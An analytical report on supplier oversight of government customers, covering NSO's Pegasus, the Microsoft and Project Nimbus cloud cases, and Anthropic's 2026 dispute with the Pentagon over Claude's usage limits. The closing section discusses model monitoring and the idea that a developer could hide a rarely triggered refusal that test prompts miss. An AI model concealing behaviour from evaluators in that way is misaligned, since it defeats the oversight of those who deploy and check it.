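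Unlike its earlier reports, NSO's January 2026 report did not disclose how many customers the company had, how many it had turned away or how many it had cut off, according to The Record.

### What researchers and journalists found

CPJ (2019) reported that by March 2019 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had identified 25 people in Mexico whom Pegasus operators had abusively targeted. The targets included journalists and one reporter's teenage son. NSO had not yet adopted its human rights policy.

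In July 2021, weeks after NSO's first transparency report, a group of more than 80 journalists began publishing stories based on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. NSO's customers in at least 10 countries had selected the numbers for surveillance, according to Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group*. Being on the list did not mean that a phone had been infected, so Amnesty International's Security Lab examined some of the phones for traces of Pegasus. It found that someone had hacked the phone of Hatice Cengiz, the fiancée of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, a few days after his murder in 2018.

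NSO told the journalists that its technology "was not used" to monitor Khashoggi or the relatives they had asked about (OCCRP, *NSO Group Responds*). The company could hardly have known this without some way of finding out whom its customers targeted. It might have checked their logs, in which case the denial was reliable only if the logs it saw were complete and accurate.

In a later case, NSO made a narrower denial, telling Human Rights Watch that it had seen no evidence of its existing customers targeting a member of the organisation's staff. Human Rights Watch (2022) pointed out that a former customer might have been responsible, or that NSO might have had incomplete information because its investigations depend on customers' cooperation.

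The abuses have continued. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) concluded with high confidence that someone used Pegasus in 2026 to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026) reported that an operator also infected a student movement member's iPhone in December 2025 and January 2026. Amnesty had already documented Pegasus attacks on Serbian civil society three times in the two years to February 2025. These cases do not prove that NSO kept serving a customer it knew to be abusive, because forensic traces identify the spyware more reliably than the agency behind it. They do show that years of public warnings about Serbia did not stop the attacks there.

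### The Entity List and the WhatsApp lawsuit

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, for supplying spyware that foreign governments used against journalists, activists and others. American companies need a licence to export controlled technology to NSO, and the department's default is to refuse one (Techdirt, *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist*, 2021). The listing limits what NSO can buy from the United States but does not bar NSO from selling Pegasus to other governments.

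The Intercept (2023) called the listing an existential threat to the company. NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying in the United States between 2020 and 2024, much of it to get off the list, according to Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*

Meta's messaging service WhatsApp had already sued NSO in October 2019. NSO had exploited a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton held that NSO had violated federal and California computer-crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*).

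On October 17, 2025, Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensatory damages. She permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users, and ordered the company to destroy any code that depended on WhatsApp. The ban probably matters more than the money. The reduced award is far below the $57 million in revenue that NSO said it had given up by cutting off customers. According to SecurityWeek, NSO had argued that an injunction could "force it out of business".

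Enforcing the ban has proved difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, saying it had found 23 new accounts and a series of malicious links that it attributed to the company. It relied on one Meta investigator, who did not explain exactly how he had linked them to NSO because WhatsApp feared that the details would help spyware makers avoid detection. Hamilton refused on October 16 because WhatsApp had not proved that NSO had violated the injunction, though she did not find that NSO had obeyed it. She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 over a similar concern about disclosing details.

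WhatsApp won because NSO had misused WhatsApp's service. The court did not find NSO complicit in what its customers did with the stolen data. Complicity is closer to what the makers of surveillance systems for Libya and Egypt are accused of in France. The people whose phones NSO's customers searched were not plaintiffs and received none of the damages.

### NSO's part in running Pegasus

NSO maintained that only its customers operated Pegasus and that its employees had no access to the intelligence customers gathered. Amnesty International's *Ruling against NSO Group in Whatsapp case a “momentous win”* (2025) reports that court documents from the lawsuit indicated that NSO itself "installs and extracts" the data from phones. Hamilton found that NSO's installation server had sent messages through WhatsApp's computers in California 43 times in May 2019.

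The documents strongly suggest that NSO Group stayed involved after selling Pegasus. They do not prove that its staff saw stolen messages, because NSO could run the servers that infect phones without reading what the spyware collects. NSO also said in 2023 that only it could change each customer's technical limits, and that it had a "kill switch" to shut down a customer's whole system remotely.

The question of access came up again in December 2026, when Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had "full access" to information that the previous government had collected by spying on him and others (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Tusk is a political opponent of the people he accuses, and his statement alone is weak evidence of what NSO could see. Amnesty told Starks that NSO's internal documents showed more limited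 access, in which NSO runs the infrastructure that delivers Pegasus and monitors customers' systems. Amnesty had earlier found evidence that a competitor, Intellexa, kept remote access to its customers' systems.

### Ownership and legal position in late 2026

The private equity firm Francisco Partners owned NSO from 2014 to 2019, and another investment firm, Novalpina Capital, then backed it. By March 2026 NSO was completing a move to American ownership under investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds, according to Panagiotopoulos. Its new chairman, David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel and former lawyer to President Trump, wants to sell to American law enforcement. Panagiotopoulos suggests that a US corporate structure might make the Entity List irrelevant to NSO, since the list covers only foreign companies.

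NSO was still on the US blacklist in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). The WhatsApp injunction also remains in force. On December 1, prosecutors in Poland announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus. Paganini's *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (2026) reports that victims elsewhere in Europe have spent years in court and received few answers because governments invoke national security.

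### Which controls changed behaviour

Cutting off a customer had the clearest effect because it ended the agency's use of Pegasus. NSO usually did this only after someone outside the company had complained, which was too late for the first victims. Technical limits may also have prevented some abuse. NSO could restrict the countries in which a customer used Pegasus, and the customer could not remove the restriction. This did not depend on the customer's honesty, but there is little independent evidence of how well it worked.

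The contract clauses did much less on their own. An agency willing to spy on journalists is unlikely to stop because it promised a supplier that it wouldn't. Another weakness of the country scores is that a government can pass a test of its institutions and still abuse a secret tool. Poland, a member of the European Union, would probably have passed. An AI provider that relies on a customer being a democracy or an ally could make the same mistake.

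Sanctions and lawsuits put pressure on NSO, which changed its leadership and spent heavily on lobbying. NSO says compliance has accounted for more than 10% of its general and administrative spending since 2022. It is much less clear that this pressure changed how customers behaved, since the attacks in Serbia came after the blacklisting, the verdict and the injunction.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

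NSO and an AI provider on a classified network have similar reasons for saying that they don't know what their customers do. Both sell to agencies that keep their operations secret, and may have to ask an agency under suspicion for the evidence against it. NSO's record suggests that a right to inspect logs is much more useful if the customer cannot refuse and the supplier publishes what it does about violations.

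A Pegasus log is also easier to judge than a record of prompts to an AI model. Each entry identifies a phone, so an investigator who finds a journalist's number has a good reason to ask for the warrant. A request to summarise 500 intercepted messages may be legitimate or abusive, and to tell which, the investigator might have to read the messages and find out what the agency did with the summary.

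Outsiders can detect the misuse of spyware more easily than the misuse of AI models. Pegasus leaves traces on the victim's phone, and companies like Apple can warn the people targeted. Almost everything the public knows about the misuse of Pegasus started with this kind of evidence or with a leak. When an agency uses a language model to select someone for surveillance, the model leaves no traces on that person's phone for a laboratory to examine. If the provider cannot see the prompts either, there may be nobody outside the agency who can make the first complaint.

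Pegasus needs NSO's servers and continuing support after delivery, so NSO could cut off a customer. An AI provider that hosts its own model has comparable power, but Anthropic could not shut off the Claude models on the Pentagon's classified systems.

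## Microsoft, Google and Amazon as suppliers to Israel's military

Like NSO, but unlike Anthropic, a cloud company that hosts a military's data on its own computers can cut the customer off. Microsoft did this to part of Israel's defence ministry in September 2025. Google and Amazon had reportedly promised the Israeli government in 2021 that they never would. The three companies mainly sell Israel storage, computing power and ready-made AI services such as translation and facial recognition, rather than licences for large language models. But like model providers, they struggle to find out what a secretive customer is doing.

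### Microsoft's first review

On May 15, 2025, after months of complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) published the conclusions of an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's Azure cloud platform or AI services to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms of service.

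*Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reported that Microsoft had acknowledged selling the Israeli military advanced AI and cloud services during the war. The company described this as an ordinary commercial relationship under its standard acceptable-use policy and AI code of conduct. It had also given the government emergency help in the weeks after Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, to help rescue hostages. Microsoft said it had approved some requests for this help and refused others, so it could evidently judge individual uses when the customer had to ask for them.

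Microsoft said its reviews could not cover how customers use its software on their own servers, or the ministry's operations in the Israeli government cloud, which other companies supply. Both limits are real, but neither explains why the review missed what journalists reported less than three months later, because the data involved was on Microsoft's own servers.

### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

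On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. The outlets interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit was using Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

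Until then, the unit had kept the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects on its own servers, which did not have room for everyone else's. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit every day to build it. Sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

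By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, in Microsoft's Dutch data centres, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The journalists could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of other army units also bought cloud services from Microsoft.

Three intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. In the West Bank it often served as a basis for arrests, and one officer said colleagues searched it for an excuse when they wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason. Several sources also said the archive had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks. All of them spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check their claims against the archive.

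Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The leaked documents apparently do not state the project's ultimate purpose, so they do not prove that senior executives knew it. But the unit had told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material, and Microsoft expected hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue over five years. One intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the data was audio and could easily have guessed what the project was for. If so, Microsoft had good reason to ask whose calls it would be storing for an eavesdropping agency.

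The Israeli military said that its agreements with companies were legally supervised and that it complied with international law. After publication, it added that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, a claim that Microsoft's findings soon made hard to believe.

### The second review and the September cut-off

On August 15, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the Guardian's allegations, with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft called the allegations "additional and precise" and said its standard terms prohibited the use the newspaper had described.

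On September 25, while the review was still under way, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within the defence ministry, including particular cloud storage and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

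Microsoft did not open any of the ministry's files, because it promises customers that it will not access their content in this type of investigation. The reviewers instead examined the company's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records were enough for Microsoft to decide to cut off service, but not to establish whose calls the unit had stored or what officers did with them. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

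A model provider that can see the customer's account could learn something similar without reading prompts. An intelligence unit that suddenly pays to transcribe and translate millions of recordings is probably processing more than its own paperwork. Billing records are less useful when a unit sends the model a steady volume of text, because memos and target files may cost the same to process.

Microsoft's privacy commitments do not fully explain why the first review failed. Most of the records that mattered in September must have existed in May, and the company was free to read them. The first reviewers may not have known where to look, or the employees who knew about the project may not have told them. Microsoft found the evidence only after reporters had named the unit, the type of data and the country where it was stored.

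Microsoft declined to tell the Associated Press whether the unit that had lost access was Unit 8200, according to *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, a report republished by Value the Markets. Other outlets, including GeekWire, identified it as Unit 8200. Smith also did not say outright that the ministry had broken its contract. He said Microsoft was acting to ensure compliance with terms that forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

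Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. When it published its final account of the affair in June 2026, it was also still selling software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation, to the defence ministry.

### The final report and the complaints that followed

Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on June 4, 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but did not say whether the ministry tried to do so.

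Microsoft announced five measures. It is changing how it vets national security contracts before signing them, and it will review its policies periodically as projects and political circumstances change. It will give employees more guidance on acceptable use, and they have a new channel for reporting concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish. The fifth measure is a review of how Microsoft oversees security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.

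The clearance review may be the most important of these. An employee in Israel who holds an Israeli clearance may learn what a project is for and be legally unable to tell a manager in Seattle. Microsoft has not said that this happened with Unit 8200, but it would help explain why the company found nothing when it interviewed its staff, even though its engineers worked with the unit daily. A reporting channel will not solve this problem if using it would break the law.

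The Decoder pointed out that nobody had examined what the military data contained, and that Microsoft did not mention staff departures at its Israeli subsidiary. In August 2025 Microsoft promised to publish the review's factual findings. Ten months later it released a few paragraphs that added little to Smith's message.

On December 7, 2026, the evening before Microsoft's annual shareholder meeting, a coalition of legal and human rights groups demanded the full findings, an independent investigation of all Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli government that may contribute to violations of international law, and an end to any supply that does. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), the groups had sent a first warning a year earlier. They argue that there is a credible basis to conclude that the contracts contribute to war crimes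 and genocide in Gaza. This is an accusation, not a court finding, but two formal letters would make it harder for Microsoft's executives to claim later that nobody had warned them.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the Data Protection Commission in Ireland, where Microsoft has its European headquarters. The complaint alleged that the processing of Palestinians' data on Azure "facilitated war crimes", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

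A second complaint, to the Dutch data protection authority, became public on December 7, 2026. It concerns Al-Munasseq, an app that the Israeli army allegedly uses to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank and that allegedly runs partly from Microsoft's Dutch data centre, according to Yakın Doğu Haber's *Sızdırılan belgeler Microsoft'un İsrail'in gözetleme altyapısındaki rolünü ortaya çıkardı*. Zazoom's *Microsoft agevola la sorveglianza di Israele sui palestinesi* (2026) reports that two NGOs asked for the investigation.

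Neither complaint establishes that Microsoft broke the law. They have one advantage over a complicity case, because a regulator does not have to prove that anyone committed a war crime before demanding records from a company that processes personal data.

### Pressure from employees and investors

At Microsoft's developer conference in May 2025, an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech to accuse the company of helping to kill Palestinians. In July, 60 investors asked Microsoft to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI tools. They had little voting power because together they held only $80 million of shares in a company worth more than $3 trillion.

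The protests and press reports led Microsoft to conduct its first review, which changed nothing. The company acted after it received specific evidence, some of it from leaked internal documents and people at Microsoft who spoke to reporters. So employees who shared information probably had more effect than those who protested, although the protests may have made the leaks more likely and the story harder for executives to ignore.

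The September decision did not satisfy the critics. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups published a letter urging Microsoft to avoid contributing to further abuses. According to ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026), a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned in mid-2026 over the company's support for Unit 8200 and told colleagues that they had the power and responsibility to act because they build its technology.

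Google employees and outside activists have protested Project Nimbus, the contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israel. Israeli officials expected such pressure before the companies signed.

### What Google and Amazon reportedly agreed to

The Nimbus contract runs for an initial seven years from 2021 and can be extended. The digital rights group EFF reports that Israel's finance ministry said the contract would give "the government, the defense establishment and others" a complete cloud service. Israel also requires its main weapons manufacturers to buy cloud services through the contract, according to *Israel’s leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services* (Biddle, 2024).

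The most detailed account of the terms comes from an October 2025 investigation, republished in The Wire, by the three outlets that exposed Unit 8200's archive. The Guardian had obtained Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. Under it, Google and Amazon may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if Israel violates their terms of service or the companies later change their policies. If they cut off service, they face heavy financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract. They also reportedly cannot deny service to particular agencies, including the military.

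Israel may use any service on the platforms as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. A person familiar with the drafting said there could be "no restrictions" on the kind of data Israel stores.

Officials wanted these terms because they feared that a foreign court, or a company under pressure from its staff or shareholders, might cut Israel off. This was a reasonable concern for a government that was moving much of its data to two foreign companies. A tax office or a hospital should not lose its records because a supplier objects to something the army did. But the reported contract gives the army the same protection as the tax office, when a narrower clause could have guaranteed service to civilian agencies and let the companies suspend military uses that broke their policies.

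### The secret signal about foreign data requests

The contract reportedly also requires Google and Amazon to warn Israel secretly if a foreign authority makes them hand over Israeli data. American courts, for example, can order a US company to surrender data it stores abroad and forbid it to tell the customer. A company under such a gag order must, within 24 hours, send the Israeli government a payment in shekels based on the dialling code of the country that received the data. The payment is 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If the company thinks the gag order forbids even this signal, it must pay 100,000 shekels, so that Israel learns of the request but not which country made it.

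Israeli officials acknowledged in the documents that this demand "might collide" with US law and force the companies to choose between the contract and their legal obligations. Some legal experts told the Guardian that the payments might violate a court's secrecy order, while others thought they might comply with the letter of the law but not its spirit.

Google said it was "false" to suggest that it was involved in illegal activity, and that it would never evade its legal obligations. Amazon said it had no processes for circumventing its confidentiality obligations. Both also denied legal wrongdoing to Android Authority (2025). Neither company answered when the Guardian asked whether it had ever sent such a payment, and Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. A company could sign the clause and never use it, so the denials do not directly contradict the documents.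 Israel's finance ministry called the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law baseless, and said it would not discuss confidential terms.

The signal could affect victims' chances of justice. If European prosecutors secretly obtained stored files to investigate a possible war crime, the government under suspicion would learn of the request within a day and could prepare for the case.

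### What Google knew before it signed

Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants assessed the contract about four months before the deal. They wrote that Google's cloud services "could be used for, or linked to, the facilitation of human rights violations", and mentioned Israeli activity in the West Bank, according to a New York Times report in the Deccan Herald. They also expressed concern about Google's reputation.

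According to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), a confidential report from before Google signed the contract shows the company understood that it could not fully monitor what Israel did with its technology or prevent Israel from using it to harm Palestinians. The report also warned that the contract might oblige Google to obstruct other countries' criminal investigations into Israel's use of the technology.

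Google would also set up a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances. The team would receive information from Israel that it could not share with Google, and would take part in training and joint drills with Israeli security agencies, according to The Intercept's article, as quoted in *Israel created a classified team inside Google*. Some Google staff could therefore know about a sensitive use of its cloud while management did not. Google's contract created this kind of gap, which may have arisen by accident at Microsoft.

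León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, said that accepting such a lack of oversight "flies against the whole idea of due diligence" (quoted in the Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel*). The institute's headline is slightly unfair. Google did assess the risk before signing, as the UN Guiding Principles recommend, but it failed to act on the findings. A Google lawyer had warned in an email that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable contract" on terms that favoured the government. If so, Google could only decide whether to bid on those terms.

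### Google's account of the terms

Google has repeatedly said that its standard cloud terms govern Nimbus. Those terms forbid uses that lead to injury, death or the loss of people's rights. The Intercept (2024) reported that, according to contract documents and an internal email, an "adjusted" policy that Google and the Israeli government drafted together applies instead. The differences between the two policies are not publicly known.

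When the Guardian asked about the contract in October 2025, Google replied that it had always been clear about the terms of service and acceptable-use policy that govern Nimbus. That statement and the leaked documents could both be accurate, because the policy may formally apply to Israel while another clause forbids Google to suspend service when Israel violates it. In an internal memo, Israeli officials wrote that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract. On that reading, Google has given up its main means of enforcing its policy.

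KQED reports that Google has also said Nimbus is not meant for secret or highly sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence. That statement describes the contract's purpose and would not stop a military customer from using the cloud for something else. It is also hard to reconcile with Google having a team whose members need Israeli security clearances.

### Amazon and facial recognition

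In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in the early months of the Gaza war. The military wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. Soldiers routinely photographed Palestinians at checkpoints, including people displaced by Israeli airstrikes. The military reportedly used Rekognition to look for hostages and people it suspected of terrorism.

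Errors in this work can be dangerous. The New York Times had earlier reported that commercial facial recognition the army was trying out in Gaza sometimes misidentified civilians as terrorists, though that report may not have concerned Amazon's product.

Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, and the military declined to discuss its contracts. But the army department responsible had reportedly notified Amazon of the upload in early 2024. If so, Amazon knew at least that a military customer was about to send it a very large set of photographs for analysis.

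### Whether cutting off a customer helps if it can move

Microsoft's standard terms allowed it to stop providing the service, but it did not know that it needed to until reporters told it. By contrast, under the reported Nimbus contract, Google and Amazon would have to pay a heavy penalty for refusing to host mass surveillance, even if they had clear evidence of it.

Competition favoured suppliers with weaker terms. Microsoft lost the Nimbus contract to Google and Amazon, reportedly in part because those companies were willing to accept Israel's conditions. After Microsoft disabled the services, intelligence sources told the Guardian that Israel planned to move the archive of calls to Amazon. Microsoft mentioned the reported plan in its final report. No one has publicly confirmed that the move took place, but the Guardian has since reported that Israel sent Amazon large volumes of other sensitive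 intelligence data.

If the archive did move, Microsoft's decision probably did little for the privacy of the people whose calls are in it. The ministry had seven weeks to prepare between the Guardian's article and Microsoft's announcement. Critics can fairly say that the decision mainly improved Microsoft's own record.

The decision may still have been worthwhile. A supplier that keeps hosting an archive it believes to be unlawful surveillance contributes to the harm, and it can end its own contribution even if a competitor takes over. Moving thousands of terabytes also takes time and money. Israeli officials took the threat of losing service seriously enough to negotiate penalties against it, which suggests that suspension can hurt a customer with fewer alternatives.

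In 2022, before the war, Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German due diligence laws might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and noted that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Unit 8200 moved its data to Europe anyway. The warning shows that due diligence laws could influence how a government planned its contracts even if they had never stopped a military supplier.

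A customer can also try to depend less on foreign suppliers. In November 2026 Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned of the risks of relying on foreign AI companies and called for independent data centres. If Israel builds enough of its own, future suppliers may have no records to examine and no service to suspend. It still relies partly on Google and Amazon, whose contract is due to reach the end of its first seven years in 2028. An extension would give both companies a chance to ask for the right to suspend military uses, though each would know that the other might agree to continue without it.

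## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over usage limits

Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the right to restrict the Israeli military's use of their services before the Nimbus contract began. The Pentagon was already using Claude when it asked Anthropic for a similar concession, and Anthropic refused part of it. Two lawsuits followed, and they are probably the most informative public source on what a provider can see and do once its model is on a military network.

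### The two red lines

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon contained two red lines, which are uses a provider will not allow even where the law permits them. These were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting a weapon choose and attack people without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the terms had always contained both limits.

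Anthropic's usage limits caused little friction for two years. One of the Pentagon's security agencies spent 18 months vetting the company and then cleared it to support top secret projects. In June 2025, officials also approved Claude for the most sensitive categories of unclassified data.

The disagreement began that autumn, in talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two red lines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons in emails with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

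Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also said that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

A company that tests a model every day is well placed to say what the model cannot do safely, though a safety objection no longer applies if the model improves enough to meet it. Whether American surveillance law is out of date is a political question, and a software company has no special authority to settle it, even if its answer is right.

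On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order was in a strategy memorandum, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". It made the department's position in its disagreement with Anthropic a rule for all suppliers, which presumably left Michael with less room to bargain.

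### A telephone call and a question about Venezuela

Michael later cited two episodes as reasons for distrusting Anthropic. The first was a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to a red line. In the memorandum he wrote to justify action against Anthropic, he called this a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

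Lin saw it as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Her order cites only Michael's account of the meeting, so it remains unclear what Anthropic's leaders proposed. Even on Lin's more favorable reading, the idea was a poor one. A commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone, and the company would in effect have been deciding whether part of an operation went ahead. The arrangement would not have revealed violations either, since an officer who meant to ignore a red line would not call. If someone did call, Anthropic would have learned about a particular operation in advance, and such knowledge can make a supplier complicit.

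The second episode followed the operation of January 3, 2026, in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic put into the court record say the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in capturing Maduro. Michael wrote that the executive's question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

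It is not clear what worried the executive, whose question might have been about Claude's ability to do the job or about whether the operation was legal. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and before the Pentagon took action, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to this use. Michael himself wrote that the contract clearly permitted the use, and he did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

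The question was ordinary by the standards of human rights due diligence, which expect a supplier to find out what happened when it hears that its product may have played a part in a military operation. A provider that cannot see prompts has to ask somebody. If a customer treats such questions as a security threat, its suppliers will probably ask fewer of them.

The public evidence about Iran is weaker. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months after the break, so the model was still on Pentagon systems in April, when an appeals court referred to "an active military conflict". But no one has publicly confirmed that Claude was used for a particular strike.

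### The February ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and that none of them had ever raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over the department.

Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone affiliated with it. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

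Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had already offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

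Agencies not involved in the dispute complied within days. The US housing finance regulator stopped using Claude, and State Department staff were told to remove Anthropic even as a subcontractor.

### Designations under two laws

A supply-chain risk designation is a US government finding that excludes a supplier from certain systems on national security grounds. Hegseth issued two such designations against Anthropic, both dated March 3, 2026. Before then, no agency had recorded any supply-chain concern about the company.

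The first designation used 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law about the Pentagon's national security systems. The second used 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. The law firm Jones Walker explains that Anthropic could challenge the first designation in an ordinary federal court, but challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. As a result, two courts ended up judging much the same conduct.

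The reasons for both designations came largely from Michael's four-page memorandum. He signed it on March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and said he thought they were "very close". Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that it did not receive the formal determination until March 19.

The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic told Lin that, if all the measures took effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. The revenue estimates are Anthropic's own, and a court order blocked many of the measures in late March, but the dispute still showed other providers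 that refusing the Pentagon's terms could be expensive.

### What Anthropic could see and do

Michael mainly feared that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. He called the model "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic responded with sworn statements from two executives, and the government offered no evidence to contradict those statements.

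According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude through training, live safeguards and a usage policy. On Pentagon systems, the only live safeguard was the monitor whose risk scores Anthropic could not read, and the usage policy was just a contract term. Of the three, only training could still affect what Claude did.

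Michael had also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic fed it new data. But an installed model does not learn or change on its own, and Anthropic had no access to it or to the Pentagon's prompts.

That left replacement models as Anthropic's only way to change Claude's behaviour. Before each installation, testers gave the new model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with those of other models and of people. The Pentagon then decided whether and when to install the model. The government did not show that these tests were inadequate, nor did it claim that its audit of existing Anthropic software had found tampering.

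This evidence refuted the idea that Anthropic had a kill switch. On March 17, Michael had said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk in new versions, and government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

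The remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into the next version of its model. Nothing suggested that it had tried to, but a determined developer could perhaps hide a refusal that appeared only in rare situations, because no set of test prompts can cover everything an army might ask. The same is true of every other provider, so the government ended up arguing that it did not trust Anthropic in particular.

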